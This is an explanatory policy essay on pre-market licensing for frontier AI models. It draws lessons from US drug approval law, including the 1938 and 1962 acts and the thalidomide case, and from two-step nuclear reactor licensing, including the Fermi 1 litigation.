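# Pre-market licensing for frontier AI, and what drug approval and reactor licensing show about it

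## What a pre-market licence is

A pre-market licence is permission that a product must have before anyone may lawfully sell or use it, granted by a public authority only after it finds that the product meets a legal standard. In the United States, new drugs need one, and since 1962 their makers have had to prove that the drugs are effective as well as safe. Nuclear reactors originally needed two, a permit to build and then a licence to run. Members of Congress and some researchers have proposed similar licensing for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Congress has passed no such law, though the law firm Crowell & Moring reports bipartisan support for bills that would require those models' developers to adopt a risk management framework (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

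Academic writers usually call this method approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes applying it to AI, defines it as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The regulator can require the firm to run tests and can veto the product based on the results. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that these two powers depend on each other. Regulators can dictate how a firm tests because the firm needs acceptable results to get approval. Carpenter and Ezell also attribute most of the system's cost to the experiments rather than the final decision.

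### When the authority says nothing

Governments have other ways of dealing with a risky product, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the authority says nothing.

Under liability after harm, a maker can sell its product without anyone's approval, and a court steps in only if somebody sues. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, a polemic against advance licensing, saw a large advantage in this, because a plaintiff has to show a real injury and the product's benefits are known by the time of the trial. He also conceded that injured people often could not prove what had caused their injury. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety regulation: whether the private parties or the authority know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for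 all the harm, whether it might escape suit altogether, and what each system costs to run. The second matters most for catastrophes. A firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak when its product could do more damage than that.

Under a notice rule, the maker tells the authority about a product in advance and may proceed unless the authority objects in time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a related scheme for AI, in which companies would first have to tell the government about planned training runs of the largest models. That is only a duty to inform, and it becomes a notice rule once the government can object. The proposal also allows for later steps in which regulators would require a risk assessment before training and might eventually require their approval as well, which would make the scheme a licence.

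An access rule requires the maker to let the authority test the product before release, but the maker needs no approval to release it. If the testers find something alarming, they have to persuade the maker or use another legal power. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, creates a voluntary version, inviting AI companies to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says the arrangement falls short of formal licensing or preclearance, and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

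Under a licence, a product stays off the market until the authority approves it, even if the authority misses its deadline. Lawyers call the outcome when the authority makes no decision the default, and it determines who suffers when the authority is slow or underfunded. Huber pointed out that an applicant for a licence loses money from delay, since its research spending earns nothing while its patents run down. The title of a statute is therefore a poor guide to what it does. A "licensing" law that treats an application as approved after 90 days without a decision works as a notice rule.

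A licence can also be required before the point of sale. *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, from the AI Now Institute, quotes a proposal by Anderljung and colleagues to require a government licence to deploy an advanced AI model widely "and potentially to develop it as well". Carpenter and Ezell give a reason to license development. Hardly anyone tries to steal a failed drug, whereas a thief who copies an unreleased model has a working model.

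### Who has to prove it, and how well

The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence. Whoever bears it loses when the evidence is missing or unclear. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be.

Huber illustrates the burden of proof with two American agencies that dealt with similar toxins. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets rules for workplaces. When it tried to limit exposure to benzene, the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that OSHA had to demonstrate a significant risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse a new food additive because the applicant has not proved it safe, without showing that it hurts anyone. Huber wrote that an agency like the FDA can win in court "by proving its complete ignorance about the hazard involved".

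The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. The Department of Labor once had a "true doubt" rule under which the claimant won such cases when seeking certain benefits, including those for coal miners with black lung disease. In *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the rule because the Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise. Congress can therefore assign the burden as it likes. A House bill of July 2026 would assign it to the government. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend an AI model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

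The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be, not who must provide it. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court said the standard serves "to allocate the risk of error between the litigants". Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because society would rather acquit some guilty people than convict innocent ones. Civil courts accept less because that concern is weaker there. Legislators can change the standard without shifting the burden. For example, they could require an AI developer to prove that its model is safe, but accept a signed statement from the developer as proof. The developer would still bear the burden, but could meet it with almost no effort.

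### Two errors, in an invented example

Suppose makers bring 100 products to an authority, and 10 of them are harmful. The authority can review 40 before its deadline. It can't guess which ones are harmful, so the harmful products are spread evenly, with 4 among the 40 it reviews and 6 among the 60 it doesn't. Assume for now that each review gives the right answer.

Under a notice rule the 60 unreviewed products go on sale, 6 of them harmful. Under a licence the same 60 stay off the market, and 54 of those are harmless. These are the two errors that any such system can make, approving the harmful and delaying the harmless. (Strictly, nobody approves anything under a notice rule, but a product that goes out because the authority ran out of time does the same damage.)

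Which rule is better depends on how much harm each error does. If H is the damage from one harmful product on sale and D is the loss from delaying one harmless product, the licence is better when 6H is greater than 54D, that is, when a harmful release is more than nine times as bad as a needless delay. Hiring more reviewers reduces both errors in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at nine. The threshold does change with how common harmful products are. If only 1 in 100 were harmful, a harmful release would have to be more than 99 times as bad as a needless delay.

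Real reviews are often inconclusive. Suppose the evidence is unclear for 10 of the 40 reviewed products, and 1 of those 10 is harmful. The authority clears 27 of the other 30 and blocks the 3 harmful ones. Whether the 10 unclear products can go on the market depends on who bears the burden of proof, while the default applies to the 60 unreviewed products.

| Default for the 60 unreviewed | Burden of proof for the 10 unclear | Harmful products on sale | Harmless products held back |
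|---|---|---|---|
| On sale (notice rule) | On the authority | 7 | 0 |
| On sale (notice rule) | On the maker | 6 | 9 |
| Off the market (licence) | On the authority | 1 | 54 |
| Off the market (licence) | On the maker | 0 | 63 |

With these numbers, the default for unreviewed products affects the outcome far more than the burden of proof does. This is easy to miss because the debate is mostly about who should prove what. If there were enough reviewers to reach every product, only the burden of proof would matter.

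The example makes the licence look better than it would if the authority could identify the products most likely to be harmful and review those first. If all 10 harmful products were among the 40 it reviewed, a notice rule would release nothing harmful, while a licence would still hold back 60 harmless products. The example also leaves out products that nobody submits. Huber imagined a perfectly safe pesticide that would earn its maker $19 million but need $20 million of tests. The maker would never apply for a licence, so the pesticide would not be counted among the products held back.

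Of the two errors, allowing a harmful product is easier to notice than delaying a useful one, because its victims can be identified. Huber argued that most people who would have gained from a delayed product do not know they lost anything, and that Congress undercounted their losses as a result. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, went further, arguing that a strong precautionary rule, which puts the burden on whoever creates a risk, gives no guidance because inaction creates risks too. Sachs, a law professor at the University of Richmond, replied that the principle already works in parts of American law, and proposed a licensing system in which chemical manufacturers would have to show that their products pose no significant risk. Sunstein's correct point that delay can hurt people is a reason to weigh the harms of both errors, and in some markets that comparison will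 still favour a licence.

### Frontier models and training compute

The AI proposals mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. Carpenter and Ezell add that such models usually cost more to develop, are prone to misuse and pose risks to society as a whole. Since "near the limit" is too vague for a statute, most bills rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. It becomes a frontier model once its training, including any later rounds that adjust its behaviour, has used more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update, in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, reported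 the same threshold in another federal bill. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

Compute is a rough way to pick which products to review first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk, further removed from danger than a model's capabilities are, but relatively easy to measure. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says lawmakers favour compute thresholds because they make potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance, but acknowledges that the thresholds have loopholes. The thresholds may also become outdated, an objection that *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) credits to Hooker. Executive Order 14409 instead relies on classified tests of what a model can do in cyberattack and defence. These tests measure the danger more directly, but a developer cannot tell from its own compute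 use whether the government will include its model.

### Two claims about licensing

Much of the case for an AI licence rests on the durability claim, which is that a burden of proof placed on developers lasts. The argument for it is about incentives. The AI Now Institute, in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), observes that a drug company cannot enter the market without approval and so has a strong motive to comply, whereas large technology firms can treat fines as an ordinary business expense. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies make more profit from new products than from old ones. Even a rich drug company will therefore apply for more approvals, so it wants the regulator to think well of it.

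The same incentives could also weaken the burden of proof. A firm with a finished product and no permission to sell it has every reason to lobby for an exemption, a weaker standard or a deadline after which an unanswered application counts as approved. None of these repeals the burden, so its presence in the statute decades later is not enough to support the claim. The claim would be better supported if the authority still rejected products solely because evidence was missing, including products that patients or investors badly want. Outright repeal, a growing share of products reaching the market through exceptions, or approvals based on weaker evidence than before would count against it. Fewer required tests would not necessarily mean weaker evidence, because the tests may have improved.

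Opponents of licensing more often make the moat claim, that a licence protects established firms from new competitors. Much of the cost of approval is fixed, so it burdens firms with the least to sell most heavily. Huber thought this was why nuclear plants kept getting bigger, since one approval for a 1,000-megawatt plant costs less than two for plants half that size. Carpenter and Ezell expect large AI companies to cope better with heavy reporting duties. They also suspect that approval regulation may work best where there are only a few firms to watch, which would give the regulator its own reason to accept an oligopoly. Supporters of oversight worry about this too. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an oversight scheme, lists disproportionate burdens on small developers and capture by incumbents among the possible harms.

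*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counters that a frontier training run is already so expensive, and involves so much internal checking, that sharing a risk assessment with the government would add no significant burden. This is plausible for a document the company has already written, but much less plausible for a licence that holds back a finished model for a year. The paper makes this argument about sharing assessments, not about requiring approval.

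A concentrated industry is little evidence that licensing protects established firms from competition, because the price of computing power would keep most newcomers out of frontier AI with or without a licence. Better evidence would be a drop in new entrants after licensing begins, compared with a similar market that has no licensing, or longer waits for first-time applicants whose products are as good as those of experienced firms. New firms continuing to win approvals and take sales from old ones would be evidence against the claim. Lobbying is harder to interpret, because an established company that asks for licensing may want protection from competitors, or may fear that a careless rival will cause an accident that leads to harsher regulation for all of them.

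## 1938 to 1962: drug makers must prove safety, then effect

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without asking the government first. Federal law had prohibited false labels since 1906 and false therapeutic claims since 1912, but it did not require companies to test a drug before selling it. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, the first of the sulfa antimicrobials, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. According to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*, 105 people died from taking it, and the outcry led Congress to pass a new law.

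### Sixty days to object

The U.S. *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) prohibited companies from selling a new drug across state lines without an application in effect for it. A "new drug" was, roughly, one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for its labelled use. The application had to include full reports of the safety tests, the ingredients, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label.

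In the terms of the invented example above, the 1938 law was a notice rule rather than a licence, with the burden of proof on the maker. An application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government had postponed or refused it. The FDA (formally the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included it) could refuse an application because the tests were inadequate, because they did not show that the drug was safe, or because there was too little information to tell whether it was safe.

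Formally refusing an application was cumbersome because the FDA had to notify the applicant, offer a hearing and issue its order before the application took effect. It could postpone that date to no later than 180 days after filing. Once an application took effect, the burden of proof moved to the FDA, which could suspend it only by finding that new experience or new tests showed the drug to be unsafe, or that the application contained a false statement. An inconclusive study that would have justified keeping a drug off the market before the usual 60-day effective date was therefore not enough to remove it afterward.

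The FDA received over 6,000 drug applications in the first nine years under the 1938 act and 13,000 in total by 1962, according to its *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*. In 1960 it had only twelve or thirteen medical officers to review them, several of them half-time. If applications arrived evenly after the first nine years, each officer had nearly 40 to review a year.

### Kelsey and thalidomide

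Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA on 1 August 1960 and received the application for thalidomide about a month later. The American company Richardson-Merrell (Merrell) had licensed the drug from the German firm Chemie Grünenthal and planned to sell it as a sedative under the name Kevadon. In her account of her career, published by the FDA, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors gave her the application because she was new and they expected no trouble with a sleeping pill.

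She also said that, because of the 60-day default, FDA reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day to make sure a letter had gone out if anything about the drug worried them. They were afraid that somebody would be "asleep at the switch" and a drug would go on sale by accident, which she understood had happened once.

Kelsey reviewed the human studies, Lee Geismar the chemistry and Jiro Oyama the animal tests. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes their verdict that the application was "incomplete in many respects". Merrell had sent reports from about thirty doctors, many of which Kelsey considered testimonials. Geismar, who had trained in Germany, found mistakes in the company's translations. Oyama noticed that animals absorbed the drug very poorly, so their survival at large doses was weak evidence of safety.

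On 10 November 1960, as the 60 days ran out, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that this letter neither approved nor rejected the drug, but gave the FDA another 60 days. The Act's section on new drugs did not provide for such a letter, but sending one was much easier than formally refusing the application. The historian John Swann told WTOP, in *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), that the 60-day period restarted several times because Kelsey kept asking for evidence. Each time, she had to tell the company specifically what was missing.

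Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for the company, had known about the letter but had not mentioned it. In May she wrote to him that Merrell had not been forthright about the evidence of nerve damage. She also began to ask about pregnancy, reasoning that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, nine months might harm a fetus. Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more studies, though it offered to put a warning on the label.

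A second Christmas, the best season for sedative sales, was approaching, and Murray still had nothing to sell. On 30 November 1961 he told the FDA that the German firm was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its American application on 8 March 1962. The Los Angeles Times (2015) gives an estimate of 10,000 babies born with deformities in more than 40 countries.

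FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* credits her with refusing to approve thalidomide. That is right in effect, although Merrell withdrew its application before the FDA formally refused it. Kelsey admitted she was very surprised by the news from Germany, because her own objections had been largely theoretical. Merrell had to prove the drug was safe, so she did not need to know that it deformed babies. If the FDA had needed to prove harm, the most it could have shown before November 1961 was neuritis, which Merrell was already willing to address with a label warning. But under the 1938 law, an application took effect by default unless the FDA acted, so the burden of proof helped only if a reviewer objected again every 60 days.

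A larger gap in the Act was its exemption for drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by qualified experts. *Orphans in the Market* notes that companies could distribute such drugs freely to qualified investigators if they were labeled as investigational. The FDA believed that thirty or forty American doctors had thalidomide. In April 1962 it asked Merrell for a complete list and received more than 1,000 names. Merrell's salesmen had told many of these doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records.

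FDA staff then visited the doctors to collect the remaining pills. *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports 17 American birth defects linked to thalidomide. By Kelsey's count, ten came from drugs that Merrell had distributed for trials and the rest from drugs obtained abroad. She thought the true total was unknowable because nobody could count the miscarriages.

The loose trials also obscured evidence that thalidomide caused deformities. A German researcher, H. Weicker, suspected the drug early and wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen similar deformities. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported any. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on sale all over the United States, so he took the lack of cases elsewhere as a sign that it was not the cause.

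### A bill about prices

The law that Congress passed in response grew out of an investigation into prices. Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly, which was investigating "administered prices", meaning prices that powerful sellers set with little regard to competition. The subcommittee had also looked into industries such as steel, cars and bread. Its drug hearings began in 1959, and Pressey (2016), in *The man who managed your marketing?*, describes how they turned into a wider critique of how companies marketed medicines. KFF Health News' *Talk About Déjà Vu* calls them the first significant congressional inquiry into rising drug costs and company profits.

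The subcommittee's report, *Administered Prices*, found that one to three large companies made the entire American output of most drugs. Smith Kline & French had a net worth of $10.8 million at the start of 1949 and earned $134.2 million after tax over the next eleven years. Small manufacturers sometimes sold the same drugs far more cheaply, but usually won only a tiny part of the market. Wilkening (2019) adds that for almost a decade different makers charged the same $5.10 for sixteen tablets of many antibiotics, and that 22 of about 1,300 companies dominated the industry.

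These figures bear on the moat claim because they describe the industry before drug makers had to prove effectiveness. The big companies already dominated when the main federal requirement for a newcomer was a safety application that took effect automatically, so the stricter law did not necessarily cause their later dominance.

Kefauver's remedy was to weaken drug patents. According to the medical news site MDedge, his draft bill would have let anyone make a patented drug after three years in return for royalties, an arrangement called compulsory licensing. (This "licence" is permission to use a patent, not pre-market approval.) The bill would also have denied patents to modified versions of existing drugs unless their therapeutic effect was "significantly greater" than the original's. This was meant to stop companies from gaining a new monopoly by slightly altering an old molecule.

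The industry opposed both ideas. Critics objected that any line between a true innovation and a minor change would be arbitrary, and that comparing drugs was hopeless when it was already hard to prove that one worked. In June 1962 Kennedy administration officials and industry representatives gave the subcommittee a replacement bill without the patent terms. Kefauver protested, the administration dropped its support, and the bill seemed to have failed.

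Then the public learned about the 1,000 doctors. Kelsey recalled that a *Washington Post* article by Morton Mintz attracted great attention, and that years of fighting over drug law "suddenly melted away". Congress passed the revised bill unanimously, and it became law on 10 October 1962. Without thalidomide there would probably have been no legislation, according to the introduction to an oral history on the FDA's website.

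Few of the proposals to lower drug prices became law. The only patent clause left in the U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) required the FDA's parent department to answer the patent office's questions about drugs. Labels and advertisements for prescription drugs now had to print the drug's common name at least half as large as the brand name, which made cheaper equivalents easier to find. Congress also gave FDA inspectors wider access to company records, but not to financial or pricing data.

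### What changed in 1962

The most important change was that a new drug now stayed off the market by default until the FDA approved it. The FDA had 180 days, or longer if the applicant agreed, to approve the application or offer a hearing on whether it could be approved. The applicant then had 30 days to request the hearing, which had to begin within another 90 days. The final order was due within 90 days of the deadline for closing briefs. If the FDA missed one of its deadlines, the company still could not sell the drug. The company could appeal a refusal in federal court.

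Congress also added effectiveness to what the maker had to prove. The FDA now had to refuse a drug if there was "a lack of substantial evidence" that it would have its claimed effect. The Act defined such evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations" by qualified experts, from which experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug worked as claimed. Each part of this test excluded something:

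- *Adequate and well-controlled.* A controlled study compares patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not, or who receive something else. Without the comparison, a doctor cannot tell a useful drug from an illness that gets better on its own. The Act left the details of a good study to the FDA.
- *Including clinical investigations.* Some of the evidence had to come from human patients. Animal tests and chemical theory were not enough.
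- *By qualified experts.* The investigators needed the training and experience to judge whether a drug works. A stack of testimonials like the ones in Merrell's application would not do.
- *Could fairly and responsibly conclude.* This is the standard of proof. The evidence had to be good enough for qualified experts to reach the conclusion responsibly, which is less than certainty and does not require every expert to agree.
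- *The claimed effect.* The maker chose the claim by writing the label, and had to prove that claim under the conditions of use on the label.

The last element did not require a company to show that its drug was better than existing ones or worth its price. A sleeping pill that worked slightly worse than a cheaper one could still pass. Kefauver had wanted to make some patents conditional on a comparison with older drugs, but the approval standard required nothing similar.

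Besides judging safety and effectiveness, the FDA had to refuse an application if the manufacturing controls could not preserve the drug's quality or if the label was false or misleading. If none of the grounds listed in the Act applied, it had to approve the drug. The Act therefore restricted the regulator as well as drug companies. The FDA could not, for example, reject a drug because the market already had enough similar ones.

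The Act also allowed the FDA to set conditions on human trials. The agency could require reports of animal tests before anyone gave the drug to people, signed promises from investigators to supervise their patients and not pass the drug on, and regular records of the results. Senator Jacob Javits of New York added an amendment that required doctors to tell patients when a drug was experimental and obtain their consent. Many patients in the thalidomide trials had not known that the drug was experimental. The amendment left a wide exception for doctors who thought that asking was not feasible or was against the patient's interests.

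FDA regulations supplied the details in 1963. Kelsey regarded the duty to submit information before the first human test as the greatest change. The filing was called a "notice of claim" for an exemption, and the requirement resembled a notice rule more than a licence.

The manufacturing rules applied to every drug, not only new ones. A drug now counted as adulterated if its maker did not follow "current good manufacturing practice", even if nobody could find anything wrong with the drug itself. Drug makers had to register each year, and the FDA had to inspect each registered American factory at least once every two years.

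After a drug was approved, companies now had to keep records of what happened to patients and report to the FDA as it required. The FDA could withdraw an approval if new evidence, taken together with the old, left the drug "not shown to be safe", or if new information showed a lack of substantial evidence that it worked. The burden of proof therefore no longer shifted to the FDA when a drug went on sale, as it had under the 1938 Act. The FDA still had to produce new information and offer a hearing, but it did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous. If there was an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, who by then oversaw the FDA, could suspend an approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

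The 1962 law gave drugs already approved as safe two years before the FDA could apply the effectiveness test to their existing claims. One of these drugs was Lutrexin, which the FDA had cleared in 1952 on safety alone. The FDA later withdrew its approval for lack of adequate evidence that it worked, without giving the maker a hearing. In *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision, and the case went to the U.S. Supreme Court.

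### Thalidomide under both laws

Merrell's application shows what difference the amendments would have made to a single drug.

| Stage | What happened, or could have, before the 1962 law | The same stage under the 1962 law and 1963 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human trials | Merrell supplied over 1,000 doctors, and the FDA knew of thirty or forty | Merrell would have had to submit animal tests and name its investigators, who would have had to seek consent in most cases |
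| No reply from the FDA | The drug would have gone on sale after 60 days | The drug would have stayed off the market |
| Weak reports from doctors | The FDA could object that they did not show safety | The FDA could also refuse for lack of substantial evidence of effect |
| Doubts after sales began | The FDA would have had to show that the drug was unsafe | New evidence that left its safety unproven would have been enough |

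The trial rules would have mattered most in this case, because the known American victims got Merrell's pills through trials. Under the new default, Kelsey would not have had to object every 60 days, and the public would have been protected even if a less stubborn reviewer had failed to act on the application. The effectiveness test, which became the best-known part of the law, probably would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug did work as a sedative, although Merrell had exaggerated its merits.

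## 1954 to 1974: reactors are licensed in two steps

Nuclear reactors needed a true pre-market licence eight years before drugs did. Until 1954, the US federal government had a near-monopoly on nuclear technology, and private companies could not use it commercially. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (U.S. Congress, 1954) let private companies own reactors and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also ran the nuclear weapons programme, in charge of licensing them. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mostly to officials' fear that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power.

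A company needed a construction permit before it could build a reactor and an operating licence before it could load fuel. Mazuzan and Walker (1984) trace this two-step procedure to the 1934 law on broadcasting. Their history, *Controlling the Atom*, was written for the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### From preliminary design to operation

A company could apply with a preliminary design and a site. It described the reactor, its safety features, the site's surroundings and how it planned to run the plant. If some technical information was not yet available, the company could say what was missing and when it would supply it. The AEC could then issue a provisional permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the missing information would follow and that a reactor of that general type could run at that site without undue risk to the public.

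AEC staff reviewed the application first. Reactor designs varied too much for universal engineering standards, so the staff judged each one individually. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, then did its own review. The commissioners read both recommendations and decided. Originally they could issue a permit without a public hearing, but in 1957 Congress required a hearing on every reactor application and made the advisory committee's reports public.

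The permit allowed the company to build the plant by a fixed date. As construction ended, the company filed a final safety analysis, known at the time as the final Hazards Summary Report, which covered the finished design and answered the questions left open at the start. The staff and the advisory committee reviewed the reactor again, and opponents could ask for another hearing. The AEC had to issue the operating licence if it found that the plant matched the application and would comply with the Act and its regulations, unless someone showed good cause to refuse. As with drugs, the regulator could not refuse an applicant for reasons outside the law.

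### Adequate protection

Before a reactor could run, the AEC had to find that it would "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act did not define the phrase and left the details to the AEC's regulations, which used "without undue risk" to mean much the same thing. The standard allowed some risk, and AEC officials openly accepted that a serious accident was possible.

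The company, like a drug maker, had the burden of proof. It could not run the plant unless its evidence was enough for the AEC to find that protection was adequate. The standard of proof was "reasonable assurance", which the AEC applied more strictly to an operating licence than to a construction permit.

The 1962 drug law went further by specifying the kind of evidence a company needed, which was controlled studies that included human patients. Reactor builders could not run comparable studies, so they offered calculations, experiments on parts and experience with smaller reactors, and experts decided whether these were enough. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the advisory committee, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Relying on judgment makes the durability claim harder to test for reactors than for drugs, because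 a regulator could come to accept weaker evidence of "adequate protection" without any change to the statute.

The Act also encouraged the AEC to be lenient. All the early power reactors got licences meant for research and development, for which Congress told the AEC to impose the minimum regulation consistent with public safety and national security. The AEC could not issue ordinary commercial licences until reactors could compete with other sources of energy.

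### The doubts about Fermi 1

The first contested case under the Act concerned the reactor later called Fermi 1, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a consortium of utilities and equipment makers led by Detroit Edison, applied to build it in January 1956. It was a fast breeder, a type of reactor that produces more fuel than it uses by turning a non-fissionable form of uranium into plutonium. Engineers knew much less about fast breeders than about water-cooled reactors.

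In November 1955 the core of EBR-I, the government's small experimental breeder, had partly melted during a test. A reactor is easier to control if its nuclear reaction slows as it heats up. EBR-I had shown signs that heat sped up its reaction, which then produced more heat, and nobody had clearly established why. The advisory committee wanted a demonstration that PRDC's design could not behave this way, and evidence that the building would hold if the core melted and the fuel fell together into a mass that could sustain a runaway reaction. In March 1956 a physicist on PRDC's team had calculated that one hypothetical accident would release as much energy as five tons of TNT, but he had not finished the calculations for two others.

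The committee reported on 6 June that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without endangering the public. It had no facts or calculations showing that the reactor was unsafe, but like Kelsey with thalidomide, it objected because evidence of safety was missing. The members disagreed about how likely further experiments were to supply that evidence. One member, Harvey Brooks, estimated his own confidence at about 95% and that of some colleagues at as low as 50%.

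Brooks thought the strongest safety argument against licensing the reactor was that nobody had built a prototype. Engineers could use experiments to answer the questions they had already thought of, he wrote, but new technology also produced surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail". He thought the committee should assess the hazard cautiously and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk the project was worth. He did not say whether the AEC should issue the permit.

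The commissioners were under pressure to show progress. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional subcommittee that PRDC would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend, although his agency had not finished reviewing the application. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the advisory committee's conclusions. The governor of Michigan asked for a copy of the committee's report, and the AEC refused.

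AEC staff were more optimistic than the committee because PRDC had agreed to run tests to answer the committee's questions. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one for the permit, with Murray against. Harold Vance, one of the majority, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

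### Two courts disagree

Three labour unions with members in the area challenged the permit, and the AEC held hearings in 1957. In 1959 the AEC confirmed the permit, finding reasonable assurance of safety "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit". It also conceded that nobody had positively established that this kind of fast breeder could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material.

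A federal appeals court overturned the permit by two votes to one in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States*. Judge Edgerton (1960), writing for the majority, held that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation, and that predicting later research would supply the evidence was not enough. He noted that about two million people lived within 30 miles of the site. An AEC study had estimated that a major accident at a typical large reactor could kill people up to 15 miles away in bad conditions, though the experts considered such an accident very unlikely.

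The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine* (1961). Justice William Brennan wrote that the AEC had to consider safety before issuing a construction permit, but could wait to make its definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the plant. He noted that reactors were changing fast and that builders might solve some problems during construction. The AEC had used the same procedure for all nine provisional permits it had issued for developmental power reactors. It had also repeatedly described the procedure to its congressional oversight committee, which had never suggested a change.

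The unions feared that the AEC could not ignore PRDC's investment once the plant was finished. Brennan answered that the law forbade the AEC to consider that investment, and that PRDC was building at its own risk. He wrote that the AEC might never issue an operating licence. If it did, the unions could go back to court, and PRDC would still have to raise the reactor's power in stages, with a public hearing at each one.

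### Money already spent

Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant" rather than the public. He thought the AEC would also want to avoid the embarrassment of having approved a "white elephant". Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same concern when the Senate debated the Act in 1954. He withdrew an amendment on the subject after the bill's manager assured him that a construction permit and a licence were equivalent. The Court's majority read that exchange as about hearings and other procedures, not the safety finding.

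Some of this pressure would exist even if the regulator did not care about embarrassment. Suppose a plant costs $44 million, roughly PRDC's estimate for the whole project, and would be worth $60 million once it could run. Refusing a construction permit loses $16 million of net benefit, while refusing an operating licence loses the full $60 million because the $44 million has already been spent. If the expected damage from accidents is $30 million, a regulator who only compares costs and benefits should refuse the construction permit but grant the operating licence if the plant has already been built, even though the reactor is no safer.

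The ban on considering the investment was meant to keep money already spent on a reactor from influencing the commissioners' safety finding. Such a ban is hard to enforce, because a court can check whether the evidence supports the finding but not whether the same evidence would have persuaded the commissioners before construction. The problem is also relevant to whether AI training should need its own permit, since developers spend heavily before they have a model to test.

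Judge Warren Burger had given the best answer to Douglas's concern a year earlier, in his appeals court dissent. He argued that $40 million or $50 million was a small gamble for the large companies behind PRDC, and that AEC members would not endanger the public to rescue them. But he conceded that in radio or television licensing, or any other mature commercial field, a large investment might have "a subtle influence" on the final decision. Congress had copied the two steps from broadcasting law and hoped that nuclear power would also become an ordinary commercial industry, which would make Burger's answer weaker.

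The alternative was to settle every safety question before construction, but the AEC said that building while research continued would save several years, and Edgerton acknowledged that this was a strong argument. A one-step licence also requires a nearly complete design at the start, which nobody had for a fast breeder in 1956. Congress did not add a combined licence to the Act until 1992.

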